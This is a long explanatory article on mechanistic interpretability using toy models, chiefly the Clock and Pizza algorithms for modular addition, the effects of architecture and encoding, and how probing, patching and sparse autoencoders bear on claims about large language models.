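# How modeling choices in toy interpretability studies affect what is concluded about large language models

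## What is a toy model, and what choices go into building one?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights over many examples to make the outputs more accurate. A large language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or trillions of weights, and no engineer decided what any one of them does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover a network's mechanism, the step-by-step computation that leads from its input to its output.

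Large models are hard to analyze, so many researchers begin with toy models, which are small networks they train on an artificial task so that they can fully analyze how the networks work. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) planned to work up from networks of at most two layers, when the language model GPT-3 had 96. Researchers have more control over toy models. They know the right answer to every input, can often test every possible input, and can retrain the network with one thing changed, using little compute. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) adds that an artificial task removes the confounding variables that come with natural language.

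Many of these studies rely on the universality hypothesis, which holds that a task has canonical solutions and that networks consistently learn them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) warns that work on single small models may be too specific to support this hypothesis. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits* argues that circuits (the groups of components that carry out a behavior) may be more complicated in large models, because those models have to handle many tasks at once. Researchers could then describe a toy model's mechanism clearly and correctly, even though no large model uses it. However, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a circuit worked out on a toy task in GPT-2 Small gave accurate predictions about a harder task in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

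### One forward pass, step by step

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, and a transformer with one layer is small enough to follow by hand. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. They used 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The input is three symbols, "a b =", and a forward pass (one run from input to output) has four stages.

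1. Embedding. Each number arrives as a one-hot vector: 113 entries, all zero except for a one in that number's own place. Nothing in this format puts 7 closer to 8 than to 90. A learned matrix converts the vector into 128 coordinates, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the position in the sequence. These 128 running values per position are the residual stream, to which each later stage adds its output.

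2. Attention. The answer has to come out at the "=" position, which so far holds nothing about a or b. An attention head brings that information over. It computes a query vector from "=" and a key vector from each position, and multiplies query and key to get one score per position. The softmax function then turns the scores s into weights that are positive and sum to one: weight i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). With weights of 0.6 on a and 0.4 on b, the head would add 0.6 of a's value vector and 0.4 of b's (each after a further learned matrix) to the stream at "=". Four such heads work in parallel.

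3. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron. Each of 512 neurons takes a weighted sum of the 128 coordinates and passes it through an activation function, here ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A second matrix adds the result back to the stream. Without the activation function the two matrices would collapse into one, and the block could only rescale and mix what it received.

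4. Output. A last matrix converts the 128 coordinates at "=" into 113 scores, the logits, one for each possible answer. The highest logit is the network's answer.

A language model goes through the same stages with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of numbers, repeats the attention and MLP stages many times, and produces a logit for every token that might come next.

### The choices, and what production models do instead

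Researchers chose every number in that description, and such choices can change the result. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which differences in training settings alone led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition.

For contrast, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek describes its settings in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger model in that series, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, about seven million times as many as the toy transformer's roughly 227,000. In the table, the optimizer is the rule that converts errors into weight adjustments, and weight decay is a form of regularization that shrinks the weights a little at every step.

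| Choice | Toy model of Nanda and colleagues | Production model |
|---|---|---|
| Task and data | One task with exact answers; about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs | Predicting text, code and mathematics from a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, then further training on instructions and rewards |
| Input encoding | One symbol per number, one-hot | Text cut into tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000 |
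| Width and depth | 128 coordinates, 1 layer | 7,168 coordinates, 61 layers |
| Attention | 4 heads over three positions (some toy models have none) | 128 heads per layer, working largely on compressed versions of the earlier text |
| Activation function | ReLU | SwiGLU, which multiplies two signals together, inside 384 selectable "expert" blocks per layer, six of them active for each token |
| Optimizer | AdamW, with all the training data in every step | Muon for most weights, AdamW for the rest, in batches of up to 94.4 million tokens |
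| Weight decay | 1 | 0.1 |
| Training length | 40,000 passes over the same pairs | 33 trillion tokens, roughly one pass over the corpus |
| Measuring method | Every possible input, and the weights themselves | Samples of prompts, and indirect tools |

The gap in weight decay is wider than the settings suggest, because AdamW multiplies the decay setting by the learning rate (the step size). The toy network's weights shrink by 0.1 percent per step and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by at most 0.002 percent, which is at least fifty times less. Production models do still use weight decay, including the newer *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), so the difference is one of degree. Weight decay matters for grokking, which is generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported it in small networks.

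Researchers sometimes leave out parts of a model because they don't understand them well enough to analyze them. Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP blocks from most of their toy transformers, partly because they had had much less success understanding them, and called this a major weakness of their work. They also left out layer normalization, a rescaling step, which they considered a more superficial change. Other assumptions seemed safe at the time but don't hold for some newer models. In the standard design, the residual stream is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, but DeepSeek-V4 widens it into four parallel streams and mixes them between layers.

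A toy network and a production model differ on all nine choices at once, so if a mechanism found in the toy network is absent from the large model, comparing the two is not enough to identify which choice was responsible. To find out, researchers have to change one choice at a time in the small network.

### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

Researchers rely on three main tools to study large models. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations, the intermediate values that an input produces. In the general procedure that Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the finished model, records the activations at one layer, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from them. Keeping the classifier linear limits what it can compute by itself. If the activations contain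 a and b but not their sum, a flexible enough probe could learn to add them, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network had computed the sum.

Probe accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, because probes can extract a lot of information even from networks with random weights. One check that Belinkov reviews is to shuffle the labels, so that a probe can succeed only by memorizing them, and see how much the accuracy drops. A failed linear probe, in turn, does not show that the information is missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones.

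Activation patching tests whether an internal activation causes a model's output by replacing it with the activation from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again while overwriting the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output shifts toward "Paris", the saved activation carried information that separates the two cases. Ablation is a cruder method that overwrites activations with zeros or with their average.

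*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a small logical example to show that the direction of a patch affects what it reveals. Suppose the right output requires components A and B together. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not recover the output, while corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If either component is enough on its own, the results reverse. Restoring therefore tests whether a component is sufficient, corrupting tests whether it is necessary, and an experiment in one direction can miss part of the circuit. Either way, the result covers only the kinds of prompts tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, that changing the metric or the way the prompt is corrupted could lead to different interpretations.

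The sparse autoencoder deals with a different difficulty. Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations.) A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard training objective, averaged over many activations:

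‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here the columns of D are the dictionary directions, and z lists how strongly each one is active. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total activity in z, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to small models such as Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. The method produces a dictionary that reconstructs the activations well, but this doesn't establish whether it is the only such dictionary or the one the model's own computation relies on.

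### Three things that could carry over

The claim that a large model works "the same way" as a toy model can mean that both use the same representation, for example that both store a number as sines and cosines of specific periods (Fourier features). It can also mean that both perform the same computation on that representation, or that both follow the same quantitative law, such as error falling with size at the same rate, regardless of their internal workings.

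Two models might both represent numbers as sines and cosines but use different algorithms to add them. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where networks share an algorithm but may encode it differently, from strong universality, where their representations also converge. They find more support for the weak form, and the similarity scores used as evidence for the strong form have proved fragile.

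Saying that two models share even a single component requires specifying what counts as the same. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five respects in which two mechanisms might match: function, position in the network, timing during training, relations to other components, and location in weight space. Trott then tracked attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs of each of four small language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads consistently emerged at around 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more. Trott measured only where the heads attended, and considers this necessary but insufficient evidence of their function.

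### Four verdicts, and the evidence each requires

Evidence from a probe is weaker than evidence from an intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If the activations at one layer accurately predict refusal, that layer may be producing the refusals, or an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusals. The correlation would look the same in either case. Overwriting the activations can distinguish the two explanations, because the refusal rate should change only if the layer produces the refusals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and causal interventions to confirm them.

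If intervening on a layer changes the refusal rate, this shows that the layer influences refusal on the tested prompts, but not that it is *the* refusal mechanism. A weak effect can also understate a component's role, because networks sometimes contain backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

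A toy result counts as confirmed when researchers have found the same thing in a pretrained language model and shown by intervention that the output depends on it in the way the toy mechanism predicts. According to Barez and colleagues, a thorough test checks whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behavior, whether the effect is specific to that behavior, and whether the finding holds with new random seeds and rephrased prompts. Few studies do all of this, so the size and number of the models tested matter too. To test a quantitative law, researchers instead train models with the relevant quantity changed and check that the measurements follow the predicted curve.

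A result is partly confirmed when only some of it has this support. The representation may be present but the computation may differ or be unknown, the evidence may be only correlational, or the finding may hold in some models but not in others.

A finding counts as an "artifact of the setup" only if someone has replaced a simplifying choice with a realistic one, kept everything else fixed, and seen the finding disappear. Failing to find a mechanism in a large model is not enough, because the search may have used the wrong tool. A result remains untested if nobody has looked for it in a language model, or if the only search could have missed it. For example, a linear probe could miss something the model stores nonlinearly.

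## Does the architecture decide how a small network does modular addition?

Researchers have gone furthest in changing one modeling choice at a time with modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number p. Nanda and colleagues worked out how their one-layer transformer adds two numbers a and b. Later in 2023, another group reported that changing only the attention stage leads to a different algorithm, and in 2025 a third group replied that the two kinds of network do nearly the same thing. All three groups agree on how the networks represent numbers.

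### Numbers as angles

On a 12-hour clock face, the hours are 30 degrees apart, and hour 12 is in the same place as hour 0. For any modulus p, we can choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and place the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p in radians. Adding p to a turns the angle through k full circles, so a and a + p are at the same point. The point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), are Fourier features of a. Consecutive numbers are neighbors on the circle when k = 1. When p = 12 and k = 5, they are 150 degrees apart, but each of the 12 numbers still has its own position.

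To find out whether a network uses such features, researchers apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of p values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. Nanda and colleagues did this to the embedding matrix of their network, with p = 113. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength, and the later stages used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The one-hot input has no circular structure, so training must have produced it. Four more networks with other random seeds also had circles, at three or four frequencies each, which differed from seed to seed.

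### The Clock

If numbers are angles, adding the numbers means adding the angles. The network only has sines and cosines to work with, so it needs the identities that relate them:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Every term on the right multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b. To score a candidate answer c, the network then uses one more identity:

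cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output matrix can store them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. This procedure is now called the Clock.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For p = 113 and frequency k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network adds the scores from all five of its frequencies.

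Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of five such cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 percent. These interventions show that the output depends on the five frequencies, but they say less about where the multiplication happens. Attention can multiply, because a head multiplies value vectors by attention weights and both can depend on the inputs. In this network, the weight that a head put on a was close to

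0.5 + γ(cos(wa + θ) − cos(wb + θ))

for constants γ and θ and one frequency per head. Multiplying that weight by a value vector that holds cos(wa) and sin(wa) gives products of the required kind. However, only two of the four heads worked this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two mainly amplified the embeddings. That leaves the MLP to produce the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, a detail that matters for the later dispute.

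### The Pizza

If attention gives every position the same fixed weight, a head can add what it reads from a and b but can't multiply them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with this kind of attention and found that the networks still solved the task, using a procedure the paper calls the Pizza.

It begins with the same circle. The network then averages the two points, and the midpoint is

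½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint therefore depends on a + b, and its distance from the center depends on a − b. Averaging the two points produces both dependencies without multiplication.

Two things are still wrong. The direction corresponds to half the angle that the answer needs, and the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) can be negative, which flips the midpoint to the other side of the center. All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the center, some on one side and some on the other. Absolute values fix both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t. This doubles the angle, and a flip makes no difference to it. ReLU neurons can build an absolute value easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Applied to the coordinates of the midpoint, the trick gives roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)|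 cos(w(a+b)), and the same trick on axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The output matrix then scores each c as in the Clock:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor comes from adding the embeddings, not from this particular way of doubling the angle. Zhong and colleagues proved that any combination of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that is symmetric in a and b contains the factor cos(w(a−b)/2).

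Adding 10 and 3 with p = 12 and k = 1 shows what the factor does. 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The Clock computes a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and a sine of (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is hour 1. The correct answer, 1, gets a score of 1, and its neighbors, 0 and 2, each get 0.866.

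The Pizza takes the midpoint, (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15 degrees and only 0.259 from the center. The absolute values turn this into about 0.183 for the cosine and 0.095 for the sine. The answer 1 scores 0.206, against 0.183 for 0 and 0.174 for 2, so the result is correct by a small margin. Adding 6 and 7 also gives 1, but their midpoint, (−0.933, −0.25), is on the opposite side of the center along the same line, and much farther out. The answers 1, 0 and 2 then score 0.768, 0.683 and 0.648, and the margin is nearly four times as large.

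Finally, the sums 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 equal 8, 10 and 0 on a 12-hour clock. The numbers in each pair sit opposite each other, so all three midpoints fall exactly on the center, and no later computation on that midpoint can tell the sums apart. The Clock can distinguish them because it adds angles. For 1 + 7, it adds 30 and 210 degrees and gets 240, which is hour 8.

When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the extra factor can still be small, falling to about 0.027 for p = 59. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With three circles, it was 91.4 percent. The network had also learned three "accompanying" circles at twice the frequency, where nearly opposite points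 almost coincide, and with all six circles it reached 100 percent.

### Turning attention up and down

Zhong and colleagues set p = 59 and trained on 80 percent of the 3,481 possible pairs. They compared two otherwise similar one-layer transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary learned attention, and devised two measures to tell a Clock from a Pizza.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over many combinations of a, b and c. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the gradients are identical and the measure is 100 percent. In a Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, so the gradients generally differ. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37 percent for the constant-attention network and 33.36 percent for the ordinary one.

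Distance irrelevance is the spread of the right answers' scores among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. A low value means that the scores depend mostly on the distance between a and b, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor. The constant-attention network had a value of 0.17, and the ordinary one had 0.85.

They also isolated each of three circles in the constant-attention network and compared the resulting logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 percent. The two formulas differ by a single factor, so either one will fit the other's output fairly well, and the 75 percent is not a sign that the network was partly a Clock.

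The most informative experiment in "The Clock and the Pizza" varied how much networks relied on learned attention. At an attention rate of r, a network uses r times its learned attention plus (1 − r) times constant attention. Among many networks trained with r chosen at random between 0 and 1, those with circular embeddings gave Pizza-like measurements at low rates and Clock-like ones at high rates, with a fairly clear boundary between them. When the width was also varied from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to give Clock-like measurements. The paper's explanation is that an attention head contributes one number per position however wide the network is, while the linear layers become more capable as they widen.

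Learned attention does not force a network to become a Clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports a network with fully learned attention and a width of 1,024 that is a Pizza by the paper's definition, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5 percent. Obtaining it took several tries. Even a network that ended up as a Clock showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training, which later faded. The paper also suggests that some networks may run a Clock on certain circles and a Pizza on others. On this evidence, the architecture makes one algorithm more likely than the other but does not fully determine which one appears.

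### Adding or concatenating the embeddings

The Pizza algorithm handles opposite numbers poorly because the network adds the two embeddings. A network could instead concatenate them, which keeps their coordinates separate. Zhong and colleagues tried both in networks with no attention and a single hidden layer. The concatenating networks had much higher distance irrelevance and were less likely to have circular embeddings. They called this difference radical and left it to future work.

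Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, give an explanation. They model what a first-layer neuron receives, before its ReLU, as a wave in a plus a wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Each neuron has its own phases φ and ψ, which shift the two waves sideways. Expanding the cosines gives

cos(wa)cos φ − sin(wa)sin φ + cos(wb)cos ψ − sin(wb)sin ψ

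Now take all the neurons that share a frequency and write their inputs in a matrix, with one row for each pair (a, b) and one column for each neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the expression simplifies to

(cos wa + cos wb)cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)sin φ

Every column is then a mixture of the same two quantities, so the matrix has rank 2. These quantities are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and they fill a disc when plotted for all pairs.

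If φ and ψ vary independently, the columns are mixtures of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and the matrix has rank 4. These four quantities place a on one circle and b on another, and the set of all such pairs of positions is a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

A network that adds the embeddings multiplies both by the same weights, so φ and ψ have to be equal and the result is the disc. Concatenation gives each neuron separate weights for a and b, so the phases can differ and the result is the torus. Adding the coordinates of the torus's two circles gives the disc. Pairs such as (1, 7) and (2, 8) fall on the same point of the disc but stay separate on the torus. This separation also explains why the concatenating networks have high distance irrelevance. These networks have no attention, so they can't be Clocks that multiply through attention, and their Clock-like score shows that high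 distance irrelevance is not enough to identify a Clock.

A more recent study shows how a network without attention gets from the disc to an answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with 512 hidden neurons that add their two inputs, with p = 23. Each neuron settled on a single frequency. Its output weights formed a wave of the same frequency, with exactly twice the phase of its input weights. The reason is easiest to see if the activation function squares its input, the case that they use for their theory. Squaring cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) produces, among other terms, a multiple of cos(w(a+b) + 2φ). Multiplying this by the output weight for c gives

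cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) · cos(wc + 2φ) = ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ)

The first term is the Clock's score for c. The last term is noise that depends on the neuron's phase. In the trained networks, the phases of the neurons at each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the network sums over the neurons. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. No single neuron adds the two numbers reliably. The doubled phase has the same role as the doubled angle in the Pizza.

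### Does the Clock occur at all?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the same analysis to the two transformers that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of a Pizza and a Clock, examining the neurons of one frequency in each. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points formed the same disc. The neurons of the supposed Clock also responded most strongly when a was close to b, which had been the distinguishing mark of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

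They then trained networks of four types: adding without attention, concatenating without attention, constant attention, and learned attention. The total number of networks is unclear, because the results section describes 703 drawn from the four types, while two appendices give 703 of each type, or 2,812 in all. The appendices' figure seems more likely, because 703 does not divide evenly by four and the authors elsewhere mention thousands of trained networks.

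For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. They then compared the distributions of these pairs across network types, using a statistical distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was at most 0.034 between networks with constant and learned attention, and 0.289 between networks that add the embeddings and networks that concatenate them. By this measure, how the embeddings enter the first layer matters far more than whether the network can learn its attention.

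The claim that the Clock does not occur goes further than this evidence. When the same authors recomputed gradient symmetricity, the distance between constant and learned attention was 0.775, which they label a very strong difference. The measure fails to separate some individual networks, but it clearly picks up something that learned attention changes. They also report that, in networks with learned attention, some first-layer neurons receive a wave in a + b in addition to the separate waves in a and b. The wave in a + b is a product of the kind the Clock requires, and it is present before the ReLU. Their description of attention as a weak nonlinearity seems the fairer summary, since attention does a little of the multiplying and the ReLU neurons do most of it.

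This can be reconciled with the original account, because the two studies measured different stages of the network. Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines of a + b in the activations after the ReLU, and in their analysis only two of the four heads multiplied anything. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured what the neurons receive before the ReLU. A ReLU applied to a sum of separate waves creates products, so both measurements can be correct. The new evidence does conflict with the stricter version of the Clock in Zhong and colleagues, where attention does the multiplying. It also comes from networks trained on 90 percent of the pairs with a very small penalty on the weights, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30 percent and strong weight decay. The released networks that passed the disc test were not from Nanda and colleagues either.

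### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by largely the same group, argues for a common algorithm at a more abstract level. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the number to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second narrows it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

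A neuron tuned to one frequency does something similar. If p = 66 and the frequency is 11, the wave takes the same value for all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6, so the neuron responds to whole groups of numbers, called cosets, at once. A prime p has no exact cosets of this kind, but a neuron still responds strongly to numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, a group the paper calls an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one such group, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of them. When p was 66, which allows exact cosets, the networks tended to learn the frequencies that produce them.

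This description implies that, if the frequencies are random, the number needed to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones grows with the logarithm of p. For p = 91 and one choice of the theory's parameters, it is about 4.5. To test this prediction, the researchers trained networks with and without attention on moduli up to several thousand, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. The one exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which received one-hot inputs directly and learned about p/2 frequencies. Adding either an embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and the paper does not explain why.

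The Clock and the Pizza can both be versions of a common algorithm in this sense. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* compares its template to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures, and says that "very different pizza or clock circuits" could compute the same features. So whether the networks "do the same thing" depends partly on the level of description. Nanda and colleagues also counted a broad range of networks as using their algorithm. They concluded that some variation of it was used by every network that generalized after training with weight decay, including one in which the cosines explained only 63.9 percent of the variance in the logits. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition, which is accurate for the output of either procedure.

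The levels are useful for different purposes. The abstract description predicts how many frequencies a network will learn, but not which sums will be hard for it. The Pizza description does predict that, and anyone who wanted to edit the network or anticipate its errors would need it. The dispute is also partly factual, because the first-layer neurons of an ordinary transformer either receive a disc or they don't. On the networks tested so far, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues appear to be right.

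### Networks without circles

Most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained were neither clear Clocks nor clear Pizzas. Among one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34.31 percent had circular embeddings. The figures for two, three and four layers were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 percent. The rest had embeddings that looked like lines or like tangled curves in three dimensions, and the comparison of the two algorithms in one-layer networks mostly left out such networks.

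The test for circularity was strict. It takes the first four principal components of the embeddings (their main directions of variation), measures how much of each one a single frequency accounts for, and requires an average of at least 99.5 percent. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes a solution to the puzzle. If one component is a wave of frequency 35 and the next is a wave of frequency 25, plotting one against the other gives a looping curve instead of a circle, even though each is an ordinary Fourier feature.

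This explains why some plots look strange, but not why so many networks failed the test, because the test rates each component separately and two pure waves of different frequencies would both pass. The explanation also doesn't account for a line that appears within a single component. Two frequencies of similar strength may have blended in the same component, which would lower the score without any change in the algorithm, but this is a guess.

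There is some evidence that deeper networks still compute with waves. Nanda and colleagues trained five two-layer transformers, and cosines of a + b − c explained between 84 and 92 percent of the variance in their logits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports replacing the neurons of networks with up to four layers by fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, the layers after the first needed waves in a + b as well as in a and b separately. A direct check would be to make the same replacement in networks that fail the circularity test and see whether their answers change. Until someone does this, the Clock and the Pizza are well-supported descriptions of about a third of the one-layer transformers and a much smaller share of the deeper ones. The one-layer networks are the best understood, but they are also the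 least like language models, which have dozens of layers.

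## How does the way numbers are encoded change what a network learns?

Nanda and colleagues gave their network each number as an arbitrary symbol, and the circles appeared during training. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) instead supplied the circle from the start in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, using a network simple enough for them to calculate in advance which tasks it could learn.

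### Supplying the circle

Their network receives the number a as the complex number ω^a, where ω = e^(2πi/p) and p = 97. This is the position of a on the circle with frequency 1. Multiplying two such points adds their angles, so ω^a · ω^b = ω^(a+b). The correct output for a task f(a, b) is the point ω^(f(a, b)).

The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the two inputs and raises it to a fixed power k, which serves as the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons:

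Σⱼ vⱼ (Wⱼω^a + Uⱼω^b)^k

Expanding the power with the binomial theorem gives k + 1 terms. Apart from a constant, each has the form

ω^(la) · ω^((k−l)b) = ω^(la + (k−l)b), for l = 0, 1, …, k

In each term, the multipliers of a and b add up to k. Training changes only the constants, and extra neurons only contribute more of the same k + 1 terms. These terms are waves of different frequencies, which cannot combine to produce a wave of any other frequency. The network can therefore compute ma + nb, for small whole numbers m and n, only when m + n = k.

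With k = 2, each neuron produces ω^(2a), ω^(a+b) and ω^(2b). Two neurons are enough to isolate the sum:

¼(ω^a + ω^b)² − ¼(ω^a − ω^b)² = ω^(a+b)

With p = 97, a = 60 and b = 50, the output is ω^110, which is the same point as ω^13 and gives the correct answer, 13. A network that cubes its inputs (k = 3) can compute only 3a, 2a + b, a + 2b and 3b, so it can't add a and b, however many neurons it has. Subtraction would need k = 97, because a − b is the same as a + 96b modulo 97. But if b were encoded as ω^(−b), the two neurons above would subtract it.

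Kam and colleagues trained the network on 39 tasks: the 35 combinations ma + nb with m + n between 1 and 7, plus ab, a² + b, a + b² and a² + b². They ran each task with k from 2 to 6 and three seeds, for a total of 585 runs, and 584 came out as predicted. All 510 runs that the algebra ruled out failed, and 74 of the other 75 succeeded. The exception was a run on a + 5b with k = 6, which succeeded with longer training and a cap on the size of the updates.

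The failing networks' accuracy stayed near 1 percent, the level of random guessing, even on the training pairs. Kam and colleagues proved that when a task is outside a network's range, the training loss stays above a fixed minimum however wide the network is, so the network can't memorize the examples either. No run showed grokking, which requires a network to fit its training data first.

### Letting the network learn its encoding

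To see how much of this came from the encoding, Kam and colleagues replaced the fixed points with two trainable tables, e₁(a) and e₂(b), which hold one complex number for each value of a and b. They changed nothing else. The network then solved 38 of the 39 tasks at every degree k and still failed only on ab, so the rule m + n = k is an artifact of the setup.

Addition with k = 3 shows how a learned encoding gets around the rule. The network can use the term e₁(a) · e₂(b)² and set e₁(a) = ω^a and e₂(b) = ω^(49b). Then e₂(b)² = ω^(98b) = ω^b, because 98 ≡ 1 (mod 97), so the term equals ω^(a+b).

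No encoding lets the network fit ab, because the architecture limits the rank of its output. The correct outputs of a task form a 97 × 97 table, with a row for each a and a column for each b. The table has rank one if every entry is a product of one number that depends on the row and one that depends on the column. Each term e₁(a)^l · e₂(b)^(k−l) is a product of this kind, so a sum of k + 1 of them has rank at most k + 1. The table for ma + nb has rank one, since ω^(ma+nb) = ω^(ma) · ω^(nb), and so does the table for a² + b². But ω^(ab) doesn't split this way, and its table has the full rank of 97. With k = 6 the network can reach rank 7, which leaves at least 1 − 7/97, or about 93 percent, of the table's squared size unexplained. The loss on ab settled at this floor, and changing the encoding didn't help.

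Learning the encoding took time, but grokking rarely returned. When the tables started from random points, training and test accuracy rose together in 186 of the 190 solved combinations of task and degree. The number of steps needed to solve 90 percent of them grew from about 3,800 at k = 2 to 7,900 at k = 6.

### One-hot inputs and delayed generalization

By contrast, an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with one-hot inputs memorized the training pairs of all 39 tasks and often grokked. On ab and the three tasks with squares, test accuracy lagged behind training accuracy by 3,700 to 7,500 steps. Kam and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to the range of functions each can express. This explanation is convincing for memorization, because a wide enough ReLU network can fit any finite table. The cause of the delay is less clear, because the ReLU network also had a different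 loss function and a weight decay setting one hundred times higher.

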